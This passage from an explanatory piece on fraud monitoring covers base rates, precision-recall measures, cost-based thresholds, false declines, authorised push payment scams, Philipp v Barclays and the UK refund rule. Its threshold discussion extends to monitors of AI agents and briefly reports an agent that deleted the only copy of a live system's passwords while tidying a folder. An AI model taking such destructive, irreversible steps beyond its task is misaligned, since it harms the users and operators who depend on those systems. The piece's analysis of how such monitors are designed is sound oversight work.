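More evidence can make up for a low base rate. Suppose that a second monitor flags half of all fraudulent payments and 5% of legitimate ones, and that its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's. A flag from it multiplies the odds of fraud by ten. A card payment that both monitors flag then has a 57% chance of being fraudulent, up from 12% with the first flag alone. But acting only on payments that both flag would reduce the share of fraud caught from 90% to 45%.

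Signals are often related, however. For two signals $x_1$ and $x_2$, the correct multiplier is

$$\frac{p(x_1\mid \text{fraud})}{p(x_1\mid \text{legitimate})}\times\frac{p(x_2\mid x_1,\text{fraud})}{p(x_2\mid x_1,\text{legitimate})}$$

The second fraction compares how common $x_2$ is among fraudulent and legitimate payments that already show $x_1$. If $x_2$ always accompanies $x_1$, the fraction is 1 and the second signal adds no information.

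Suppose that a new device, an unfamiliar IP address and an unfamiliar country each appear in 40% of fraudulent card payments and 2% of legitimate ones. Each signal alone then multiplies the odds of fraud by 20. If the signals were independent, all three together would multiply the odds by 8,000, and a payment with all three would have a 55% chance of being fraudulent.

But a customer who pays for something from a hotel computer abroad sets off all three signals at once. Suppose the three appear together in 30% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. The correct multiplier is 30, and the chance of fraud is less than 0.5%. A monitor that treated the signals as independent would overstate that chance, because it would count one trip abroad as three pieces of evidence.

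The LinkedIn formula in the previous section makes this simplification when it multiplies the ratios for address and browser. Models that learn from past fraud can allow for signals that occur together, but a new signal may then be redundant. Stripe once added a signal to Radar for whether a business was under a distributed fraud attack. It helped less than the engineers expected, because the model was already picking up the pattern from other data.

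Information from a different source is more likely to improve detection. *Project Hertha*, by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested this on simulated data covering 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions. It compared banks, which know their own customers well, with a payment system operator, which sees transactions between all the banks but has less detail on each. Working alone, the banks found 44% of the accounts involved in money laundering and the operator found 39%. The banks found 12% more of these accounts when they also had the operator's findings, and 26% more when the laundering patterns had not appeared in the training data. The gain on familiar patterns was probably smaller because the banks could already detect much of what the operator saw.

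Hertha also shows that the base rate depends on whether the monitor judges transactions or accounts. Only 0.04% of the simulated transactions were illicit, compared with 1% of the accounts, so a monitor that judges whole accounts starts with a base rate about 25 times as high. But an account's pattern may become clear only after some of the money has gone.

### Choosing a measure of performance

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost useless for judging how well a monitor detects rare events. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.985% of European card payments. The monitor in the worked example, which catches 90% of the fraud, would score lower, at 99.90%.

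Researchers often use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. It plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This area is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random flagging.

The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, but a payment monitor can use only the very lowest. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axis of one of his plots at 0.01% to make the useful part visible.

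Two hypothetical monitors show how much information the area under the curve can leave out. Each monitor's curve is two straight lines that meet where recall is 80%.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at 80% recall | 0.01% | 1% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Precision on card payments at 80% recall | 55% | 1.2% |

The areas are almost equal, but monitor B produces a hundred times as many false alarms for the same amount of fraud caught.

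A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, shows the difference clearly. At 80% recall, monitor A's precision is 55% and monitor B's is close to zero. Random flagging gives a precision equal to the base rate. Average precision, the area under the curve, summarises it in one number. The BIS Innovation Hub used this measure in Project Hertha and reports that, according to industry feedback, an average precision above 30% is high for such tasks. Random flagging of accounts would have scored about 1%.

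The project also compared models at a single threshold by having each flag the riskiest 1% of accounts. Since about 1% of accounts were illicit, each model flagged about as many accounts as there were illicit ones, so precision and recall were roughly equal. The banks' 44% recall therefore means about 44% of the accounts they flagged were illicit.

Unlike the ROC curve, a precision-recall curve changes with the base rate, so results from different data sets are not directly comparable. At the same threshold, the monitor from the worked example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half of the payments were fraudulent, but only 12% on real card payments. Test results for monitors of AI agents also need to be adjusted for the base rate, as a later section explains.

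## What false alarms cost and where the threshold goes

If a bank blocked every card payment flagged by the monitor in the previous section, it would stop about seven legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. That could still be the right policy, because a missed fraud may cost far more than a false alarm. The best threshold depends on both costs and on whether the bank can do something milder than blocking.

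### When blocking is worth it

Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, $L$ the loss from letting a fraudulent payment through, and $c$ the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Allowing the payment costs $pL$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)c$. Blocking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)c < pL, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{c+L}$$

If a missed fraud costs £500 ($L$) and a false alarm costs £20 ($c$), the threshold is 20/520, or about 4%. At a 10% chance of fraud, allowing the payment costs £50 on average and blocking it costs £18, so blocking is cheaper even though nine in ten such payments are legitimate.

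*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions. In its example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud or help catch the criminal. With these illustrative figures, the bank should refuse a $500 payment if the chance of fraud is above 5.5%, and a $100 payment if it is above about 15%.

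The rule applies to each payment's probability of fraud, not to the precision of the alerts as a whole. Alerts with 12% precision may include some payments with a 50% chance of being fraudulent and others with a 1% chance. If the threshold is 4%, the bank should let the payments with a 1% chance through.

A drop in precision does not necessarily mean that the monitor has got worse, because precision also depends on the base rate. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of France's Observatory for the Security of Payment Means calls it a mistake to abandon a monitor over such a drop, since its performance will recover if fraud rises again.

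### Three zones

Suppose the bank can also challenge the customer. The challenge costs £1 in time and annoyance and stops 90% of fraud, so the average total cost is £1 plus a tenth of the expected fraud loss, or $1+50p$.

| Probability of fraud | Allow | Challenge | Block | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.50 | £1.05 | £19.98 | Allow |
| 1% | £5.00 | £1.50 | £19.80 | Challenge |
| 10% | £50.00 | £6.00 | £18.00 | Challenge |
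| 40% | £200.00 | £21.00 | £12.00 | Block |

Allowing and challenging cost the same when $500p=1+50p$, so $p=1/450$, or about 0.2%. Challenging and blocking cost the same when $1+50p=20(1-p)$, so $p=19/70$, or about 27%. The bank should therefore allow payments with a fraud probability below 0.2%, challenge those between 0.2% and 27%, and block the rest.

Because card fraud is rare, even a challenge needs fairly strong evidence. At the European base rate of 0.015%, the evidence must multiply the odds of fraud by about 15 to justify a challenge and by about 2,500 to justify a block. If a challenge were not an option, a factor of about 270 would be enough to justify a block.

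The middle zone shrinks if challenges stop less fraud. If they stopped only 30% of it, the bank should challenge payments with a fraud probability between 0.7% and 5%. A later section covers how well challenges work in practice. The calculation assumes that genuine customers always pass the challenge. If 5% of them failed and their payments did not go through, challenges would become worthwhile only above a fraud probability of about 0.4%.

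*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes an app that asked customers to verify their cards when it flagged a payment as suspicious, using a tool called Daredevil. Over three months, the app flagged 12,474 payments and let 7,612 of them through. Only 12 of those led to chargebacks, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and gets the money back. Blocking every flagged payment would therefore have stopped about 7,600 that nobody disputed, though some of these may have been fraud that the victims did not report. The app's operator did not disclose how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were legitimate.

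The zones are only useful if the monitor's score is a reliable probability. Elkan notes that naive Bayes models tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A bank can avoid this problem by trying different thresholds on past payments and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *SecureBank* (2025) does this on the assumption that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, a ratio set for the experiment and not estimated from real banking costs. The chosen threshold caught 85 frauds and missed 13, with 34 false alarms.

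### Fewer false alarms at BBVA

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) shows how much the assumed costs matter. The study used about 900 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA, covering roughly three years, and matched 111,897 of them to fraud reports.

Their software automatically summarized each card's history, such as the average payment and the number of different merchants. It could also combine calculations, for example by finding the hour of each payment and then averaging the hours to see when the customer usually used the card. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, learned to predict fraud from more than 230 features.

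The researchers set the threshold to catch at least 89% of fraud and tested the model on 1.85 million further transactions. Its precision was 41%, compared with 12% for BBVA's existing system. But the model would have cost the bank more, so they tried a threshold that accounted for the size of each payment.

| | False alarms | Their cost | Missed frauds | Their cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
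| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,000 | 4,741 | €125,000 | €445,000 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | €39,000 | 5,247 | €639,000 | €678,000 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | €184,000 | 4,729 | €72,000 | €255,000 |

With the first threshold, the new model missed only about 500 more frauds than the existing system, but the frauds it missed were much larger. The researchers then multiplied each payment's probability of fraud by its amount before applying a threshold, so a large payment needed less evidence to trigger an alert. Precision fell to 22%, but total cost also fell, to €190,000 less than the existing system's, and the new model raised 54% fewer false alarms than that system.

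The second threshold is cheaper only because Wedge and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm so low. They assumed that half of the wrongly blocked sales would not go through on that card and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on those, which comes to roughly €1 per false alarm. This leaves out the merchant's lost sale, the customer's annoyance and the analysts' time. If each false alarm cost more than about €7, the first threshold would have been cheaper. At €20 each, the total would have been about €1.7 million with the first threshold and €2.7 million with the second.

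The test also covered only cards with at least one fraudulent transaction. About 2.3% of those cards' transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the full data. If the false-positive rate stayed the same across all of BBVA's cards, the amount-weighted model's precision would fall from 22% to about 0.2%. So the savings can't simply be scaled up to a year of payments. The researchers also had not yet tested the model on live payments.

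Other researchers have made thresholds depend on the amount too. In *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and any alert, right or wrong, costs the same as investigating it. An alert is then worthwhile if the probability of fraud exceeds the investigation cost divided by the payment amount. If an investigation costs £5, the threshold is 1% for a £500 payment and 10% for a £50 one.

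*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) likewise calculates a separate threshold for each transfer. The paper scores a model by the share of fraud losses it would save after subtracting the cost of investigations. Adjusting a threshold to costs is now routine enough that scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a tool for it. The documentation cites Elkan.

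### How often genuine customers are refused

Public figures on false declines are scarce. The best-known come from Javelin, a US research firm that sells reports to the financial industry. According to Javelin's 2015 study, as reported by the trade publication Digital Transactions, about 15% of US cardholders had at least one payment declined in the previous year because of a mistaken suspicion of fraud. These payments came to $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud.

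That comparison exaggerates the cost of false alarms. The $118 billion is the full value of the sales, but some customers would have paid another way, and a shop that loses a sale still has the goods. The $9 billion covers only the fraud that got past the banks' controls, so it does not show what fraud would cost without them. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), a later Javelin report, found that false declines affected 6.7% of consumers in 2017. The problem may not have halved, because the earlier figure was a share of cardholders rather than consumers.

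In *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection*, Ali, Groß and van Moorsel (2020) made card payments on two websites that used 3-D Secure 2.0, a system for checking online card payments. They varied the amount, the region and the data about the computer to see which payments were declined. In the card's home region, fewer than 5% of ordinary payments failed, but 40% failed when the researchers changed one factor. From a foreign region, about 60% failed with nothing else changed, and changing the amount or the computer data as well made failure almost certain.

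The researchers were presumably entitled to use the cards, which would make all these refusals false alarms. But they designed the payments to trigger the system, so ordinary travellers may be refused less often.

### What a £20 false alarm leaves out

The £20 in the worked example is meant to cover a refused payment and the annoyance it causes. Some customers also leave, and in Javelin's study 39% of the affected cardholders stopped using the card. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. Visa sells fraud-detection services, and customers with many declines may be more likely to switch for other reasons.

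The effect on the threshold could still be large. Suppose a customer is worth £200 to the bank over the coming years. If 5% of wrongly blocked customers leave, the average cost of a false alarm rises from £20 to £30, and the threshold for blocking rises from 27% to 36%. If 39% leave, the cost is £98 and the threshold is 66%.

Freezing an account can do more harm than refusing a payment, because the customer loses access to all the money in the account. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. The customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average.

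The CFPB (2022) judged the freezes unfair because "lesser restraints were available". According to the consultancy Klaros, the order prohibited Wells Fargo from freezing an account when a milder measure, such as holding a single item, would prevent further fraud. An order against Bank of America earlier that year prohibited freezes based solely on an automated filter.

*CFPB Orders Wells Fargo to Pay $3.7 Billion*, a consumer guide from ClassAction.org, puts the compensation for each customer whose account was frozen at $150 or more. If a wrongful freeze costs $150 and a correct one prevents a $500 fraud, freezing an account is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 23%. The $150 is a legal minimum, so the harm may be greater for someone who could not pay rent.

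Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, estimates from its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* that 700,000 adults, or 1.4% of those with an everyday account, had one frozen or suspended in the past year and considered it a problem. Half of the 67 respondents in this group had to provide documents to prove their identity. The figures include justified freezes and freezes for reasons other than fraud.

An average cost also doesn't show how unevenly errors fall across customers. At Telenor, people who rarely logged in faced far more challenges than daily users, and Ali and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who live or travel abroad face more refusals. Such customers may also lose more from each error. For example, a traveller without a second card to try may be stranded.

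A bank can check for this problem by comparing false-positive rates between groups. *Doing good by fighting fraud* tested whether Daredevil penalised people with slow phones, and found that blocked and approved phones processed images at about the same speed. That comparison couldn't show whether the tool wrongly blocked more customers in one group, because the app didn't report which blocked payments were legitimate.

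Analysts' time is also limited. Wedge and colleagues describe control centres where analysts examine alerts around the clock, at high cost. In an illustration by the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, staff must check 20% of payments to cover 70% of fraud. A bank with a million payments a day would then need to make 200,000 checks a day. At five minutes per check, that would take about 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

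Too many alerts may also make analysts careless, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose that one threshold flags 80% of fraud and analysts recognise 95% of the real alerts, so the bank catches 76% of fraud. A lower threshold flags 90% of fraud but produces ten times as many alerts. If tired analysts then recognise only 70% of the real ones, the bank would catch 63% of fraud and lose more money to it than with the higher threshold.

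These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how quickly fraud analysts' attention declines. Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that people do not reliably heed security warnings, but that research concerns ordinary users, not trained analysts.

### When an action cannot be undone

The thresholds rise if the bank can usually recover a fraudulent payment, because the expected loss $L$ is smaller, and fall if the damage is large and permanent. In the table, a wrong block still costs £20 and a challenge £1, and a challenge is still assumed to stop 90% of bad actions. The last row is based on the agent that deleted the only copy of a live system's passwords while tidying a folder.

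| Action | Expected loss if bad | Challenge from | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 payment, recovered four times in five | £100 | 1.1% | 63% |
| £500 payment, never recovered | £500 | 0.2% | 27% |
| Deleting the only copy of the passwords | £50,000 | 0.002% | 0.4% |

With a backup, the same deletion might cost only £2 of someone's time. Spending £1 to ask the user would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake was above 56%.

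Bhatia and Neuman propose setting an agent's thresholds mainly by reversibility, so that the harder an action is to undo, the more confident the monitor must be that the user wants it. They argue that reversibility deserves priority over other measures of risk because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied.

Reversibility is also often easier to judge than intent, since a developer may know that a tool deletes files permanently. Bhatia and Neuman point out that a threshold for intent is hard to calibrate, because users' feedback shows what they tolerate, which may differ from what they meant.

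Under the cost rule, reversibility matters, but so does the size of the loss. An irreversible £1 payment puts less at risk than a £5,000 payment that the bank has an even chance of recovering. An agent cannot unsend an email, yet most emails are harmless. A monitor that required confirmation for every irreversible action would interrupt users constantly, and Bhatia and Neuman themselves warn that this trains users to approve without reading.

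Blocking can also cause an irreversible loss. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a user asks an agent to secure a rental flat. The agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application is not completed, and to send only the documents the application requires. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's own agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly detects that sending these would exceed the agent's permission and stops the process. The user keeps the documents private but loses the deposit, and receives only a generic error message.

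The rule for blocking assumed that a correct block costs nothing. If stopping forfeits a deposit $D$ whether or not the alert is right, blocking is worthwhile only when

$$p>\frac{c+D}{c+L}$$

Here $L$ is the harm to the user from handing over the documents. With a £300 deposit, a £20 cost for other disruption and a £2,000 privacy loss, the threshold is about 16%. If the user would accept the privacy loss for £250, blocking is never worthwhile, even when the demand certainly exceeds the permission. A person dealing with the agency could negotiate, or decide to hand over the documents to save the deposit. The monitor has no information about how much the user values privacy, so it cannot make that choice well.

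Bhatia and Neuman therefore propose that when stopping a task would cause an irreversible loss, the monitor should first let the user choose which loss to accept. The user would see a short summary of what the agent has completed and undone, what is still pending and what can't be reversed. This works only if the user is available before the deadline, and they leave open what to do when the user is asleep or offline. A block also does less damage if the agent can finish the task another way, which a later section discusses.

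For actions that software can reverse, they propose choosing the remedy in advance and attaching it to the agent's permission, so it remains available when another company's agent takes over. They worry that easy recovery would tempt developers to let agents guess more often, but they have not measured this. Under the cost rule, more guessing is reasonable if recovery restores everything. It becomes a problem when the developer saves money by asking less often and the user loses whatever recovery fails to restore.

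## When the real customer has been deceived

A criminal who can persuade an account holder to pay does not need her password or phone. The account holder logs in on her usual device, types as she always does and passes every check, because she is the right person. But she believes something false, such as that the money is going to a safe account at her bank, or to a man she has met online. This is called an authorised payment scam or, in Britain, authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

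### How the scam works

Leggatt's judgment in the Philipp case describes one such scam in detail. In February 2018 a fraudster contacted Mrs Philipp's husband, Dr Robin Philipp, and claimed to be investigating a fraud at HSBC and at Tilney, an investment firm where he had substantial savings. Some of the calls appeared on his phone to come from the National Crime Agency and a real detective's mobile.

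On 5 March that detective visited the couple and warned them she believed someone was defrauding them. The fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. The same day, Dr Philipp moved £950,000 from Tilney to his wife's current account. On 10 March they went to a Barclays branch together and asked to send £400,000 to Lambi Petroleum Ltd in the United Arab Emirates. Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later they sent £300,000 to a second company in the Emirates. After the bank froze the account, they phoned its fraud department and invented an urgent contract to get the block lifted. They realised the truth only after the detective's third visit, on 26 March.

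No identity check could have exposed this, since the couple came to the branch in person. The signs of trouble were that a very large sum had just arrived in the account and that most of it went to two companies overseas within days.

European figures also suggest that authentication does little against this kind of fraud. Payment firms applied strong customer authentication to about 77% of credit transfers by value, and the EBA and ECB found higher fraud rates among those transfers than among the rest, so most of the fraud probably passed the checks. The EBA and ECB think the rates are higher because firms tend to apply authentication to larger and riskier payments, so the comparison doesn't show that it is useless.

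### How much people lose

Fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area totalled €2.5 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of the losses. Manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of the €2.5 billion.

In Britain, scams are growing while other payment fraud is shrinking. The figures in the table come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, which compiles them from its members' data.

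| | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Cases in 2025 | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £744.2m | £703.4m | −5% | 3,814,128 | £184 |
| Authorised payment scams | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% | 248,070 | £2,323 |

Scams were 6% of the cases but 45% of the losses. The gap between scam losses and unauthorised losses narrowed further in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Compared with a year earlier, scam losses rose 22% to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million.

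UK Finance divides scams into two groups. In malicious redirection, the customer means to pay someone genuine, such as her solicitor, but a criminal diverts the money. This group also includes bank impersonation. In malicious payee fraud, the customer pays the person she meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster. Malicious redirection accounted for more than half of scam losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to malicious payee fraud rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

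The averages below, calculated from UK Finance's totals, show how much the payments vary.

| Type of scam | Group | Losses in 2025 | Payments per case | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice or changed bank details | Redirection | £41.3m | 1.6 | £11,080 |
| Impersonating the bank or police | Redirection | £55.5m | 3.2 | £2,890 |
| Investment | Malicious payee | £221.5m | 3.8 | £3,870 |
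| Purchase | Malicious payee | £118.1m | 1.5 | £450 |
| Advance fee | Malicious payee | £58.4m | 3.5 | £700 |
| Romance | Malicious payee | £39.2m | 9.7 | £640 |

An unusually large payment may be a sign of a fake invoice or a bank-impersonation scam. Payment size is much less useful for detecting purchase and romance scams, where a typical payment is no larger than the deposit on a holiday cottage.

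### What the bank can see around the payment

A criminal posing as the bank may stay on the phone and dictate each step, so an active call during a payment is suspicious, although people also make genuine payments while talking to a builder or a relative. The bank's app or the mobile network may be able to detect the call. UK Finance mentions a scheme called Scams Signal, in which mobile networks pass signals to banks in real time, but its description gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

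Some criminals ask to control the victim's computer remotely, on the pretext of fixing a problem. Monitoring software can look for signs of remote access, but genuine support staff use the same tools. The signal may also be becoming less useful. BioCatch, a company that sells behavioural monitoring to banks, reports that criminals now rely less on remote access and more on manipulating people.

Hesitation is another possible clue. Someone following instructions may pause before each step, or type an account number in short bursts as the caller reads it out. But a customer copying the number from an invoice may pause and type in much the same way.

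A new payee is easier to detect, but genuine payees are also new at first. The signal also applies only to the first payment to an account, so if a romance scam victim sends all ten payments to one account, the other nine do not trigger it. UK Finance points out that investment scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the larger ones harder to detect. A monitor that keeps updating the customer's profile would gradually count the scam payments as her normal spending.

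The bank can also ask what the payment is for. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) examines whether knowledge drawn from scam reports can help detect scams during customer-service conversations. In one example, a customer reveals the scam by explaining that someone demanded $500 in gift cards to stop an immediate power cut. Dr Philipp's answer to the cashier, however, concealed the scam he had fallen for. Victims also often ignore warnings, as a later section discusses.

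Payee-name checks compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Frontier Economics reports that the British version, Confirmation of Payee, now covers about 99% of transactions on Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant bank transfers. The check can expose a redirected payment. For example, if a criminal emails a house buyer false bank details for her solicitor, the name on the account should not match the solicitor's.

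A name check is little use when the payee is the fraudster, because the customer enters the name the fraudster gave her and it matches the account. The Philipps knew they were paying Lambi Petroleum, so a name check would probably have passed their payment too. Malicious payee fraud grew while redirection fraud declined, which fits this pattern. These trends don't show how much fraud the checks prevented, since banks were also improving their warnings and monitoring.

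### What the receiving account shows

The cottage itself may be fake. UK Finance links a 65% rise in advance-fee losses partly to criminals who take deposits for holiday rentals that do not exist. The customer searches for a cottage, chooses one and pays £500 from home without anyone hurrying her, just as she would if the cottage were real. The difference is in the account that receives the money, which may have been opened last month, taken deposits from twenty strangers and been emptied within minutes each time.

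Criminals often collect the money through mule accounts, which belong to people who pass on stolen funds, sometimes for a fee. The receiving bank can watch for accounts used this way, but the paying bank usually can't unless someone shares the information with it.

Banks sending payments through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, can consult a central directory that holds the age of the recipient's account, how many payments the recipient has settled, and any fraud markers. *PixSim* (2026) simulates the system and measures how well each piece of information separates scam payments from legitimate ones. The best single signal was the number of payments the recipient had settled over the past year, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.986. The amount, the amount compared with the sender's average, and whether the payee was new each scored above 0.90.

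This supports using the recipient's history, but the simulated criminals' behavior reflects the model designers' assumptions. For example, about 40% of the scam payments went to recipients who already had a fraud marker, and *PixSim* acknowledges that no publicly available figure supports that share.

A signal with an area of 0.986 could still produce mostly false alerts. For example, it might flag 98.2% of fraud and 1% of legitimate payments. At the simulation's fraud rate of 0.0056%, only about 1 in 180 of its alerts would then be real. The rarity of fraud also made training difficult. Under the software's standard rule for when to stop training, six of ten runs ended before the model had learned to recognise scams.

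Data on real payments also show that scams are concentrated at certain receiving firms. Frontier Economics compared British payment firms by the value of scam money they received in 2023 as a share of all incoming payments. The rates at the worst firms were 25 to 40 times those at the best, compared with 12 to 14 times among sending firms. The receiving firm was therefore a better indicator of scam risk than the sending firm.

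Knowing which firm will receive a payment does not give a bank enough evidence to block it. On average, £181 of every £1 million sent was lost to scams, or about 0.018%. Even at a firm with ten times that rate, more than 99.8% of the money received would have been legitimate. The bank needs the history of the particular account receiving the payment, but Frontier found that British firms still had trouble sharing data in real time. Sharing is worthwhile only once most firms take part, smaller firms face high costs for uncertain benefits, and efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

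For these scams, facts about the recipient and the circumstances of the payment are generally better evidence than the customer's usual behaviour. Her history still helps by showing whether the payee is new or the amount unusual. But the recipient's history can distinguish a real cottage from a fake one, which hers can't, and it is the same whether she or her AI agent sends the money.

### Does behaviour reveal coercion?

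Companies that sell behavioural monitoring dispute that the customer's behaviour is such limited evidence. UK Finance (2026), announcing its fraud figures, quotes Jonathan Frost of BioCatch: "Behavioural intelligence can expose manipulation". This is plausible, because such a monitor checks whether the customer is acting as she normally does when she pays someone, not whether she is the right person. A frightened customer taking orders over the telephone may well act differently.

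But BioCatch gives no detection or false-alarm rates with the statement, and it has a commercial interest in it. BioCatch also reports a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 at nine British institutions. That figure is based on the attempts it counted and doesn't show what share it caught or how many genuine payments it flagged.

Coercion is also much less common than deception. Impersonation scams, where pressure from a caller is most likely, made up about 10% of British scam cases in 2025 and 16% of the losses. Criminals can also pressure investment and romance victims, so coercion's share could be higher. But 71% of the cases were purchase scams, and someone buying a car that does not exist has little reason to behave differently from someone buying a real one.

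The Philipps' case shows that victims can appear determined to pay even when a criminal is directing them. They spoke to a cashier in person and confirmed both transfers by telephone. Staff trained to recognise scams might have noticed something, and there is some evidence that such training works. In April 2025 a British bank employee called the police about two customers who had paid £16,000 for work on their gutters and come back to pay another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van.

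UK Finance credits the scheme behind that call, the Banking Protocol, with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. The total does not show how much of this came from staff noticing the customers' manner. In the roofers' case, software watching only the customer's typing would miss two facts about her situation, the repeated demand for money and the van outside.

### The bank's duty to pay

A bank that suspects a scam also has to know whether it may refuse to pay. Mrs Philipp argued that Barclays had a duty not to carry out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could owe such a duty, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2023.

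Leggatt reasoned that a bank that refused a customer's clear instruction would ordinarily breach its contract with her. The contract could expressly allow the bank to refuse, but Barclays' standard terms did not. In his view, regulators and Parliament should decide whether banks bear the losses.

Mrs Philipp relied on the *Quincecare* line of cases, in which a bank must make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is defrauding the customer. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), these cases did not help her because she gave the instruction herself, so inquiries could not have revealed that it was unauthorised.

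A suspicious instruction from an agent can therefore require an inquiry that the same instruction from the customer would not. *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that the Court of Appeal has since confirmed that this duty arises only if the bank has reason to believe the agent lacks authority, and that banks have no general duty to investigate.

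The Supreme Court left one part of Mrs Philipp's claim open. She reported the fraud on 27 March 2018, and Barclays first tried to recall the money about two months later. The court held that the facts needed fuller investigation to decide whether the bank had a duty to act sooner and whether doing so could have recovered any of the money.

### What changed when banks had to refund victims

In June 2023, before the judgment, Parliament passed a law requiring the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make refunds compulsory. The rule took effect on 7 October 2024. The customer's bank must normally refund her up to £85,000 within five business days, and the receiving bank pays half. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, though neither exception applies if a customer's vulnerability left her less able to protect herself. The rule excludes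 international payments, so it would not have helped the Philipps.

The main change was in who had a financial reason to stop a scam. Under the earlier voluntary code, participating firms refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firms that received the stolen money generally paid nothing.

The cost rule from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose blocking a legitimate £500 payment costs a bank £20, and ignore the £100 deduction.

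| Bank's position | Its share of a £500 scam | Blocking saves the bank money above |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank that refunds 17% | £85 | 19% |
| Receiving bank before the rule | £0 | Never |
| Either bank when each pays half | £250 | 7% |
| One bank that pays the full loss | £500 | 4% |

The scam causes £500 of harm in every row. A bank that bears little of that harm can save money by allowing payments that it would block if it counted the customer's loss as its own.

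Frontier Economics found that firms responded roughly as expected from these incentives. Most improved their monitoring of outgoing payments, and many introduced more targeted warnings and specialist teams to talk customers out of suspected scams. Firms also strengthened their checks for mule accounts. Those outside the old code were more likely to report major new investment. One told Frontier that its chief executive led a review in response to the rule, and that it then introduced new machine-learning models, payment holds and stronger monitoring of incoming money. By its own comparison, its losses were about half what it had forecast.

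Early detection matters because banks recover little once the money has gone. Under the new rule, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

Frontier's evaluation, which the PSR commissioned and published in July 2026, estimates that the value of scams over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, from its 2023 level. Scam losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments also fell, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but it rose again in spring and summer 2025 as low-value scams increased.

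The rule applied to all firms at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group to compare them with. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the incentives, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because firms with unusually high rates in one year would tend to move closer to the average anyway, and they had more room to improve. In interviews, firms also named the rule as a reason for their spending, which strengthens the case that it caused the fall.

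Frontier estimates that the rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that take longer to surface fell at the same rate, and the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks a net benefit is likely, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

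The share of scam losses refunded to victims rose from 54% to 65%, according to Frontier. The PSR (2026) reports 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but counts only losses that the rule covers. Frontier found no evidence that refunds had made customers careless, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the PSR plans a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the rule.

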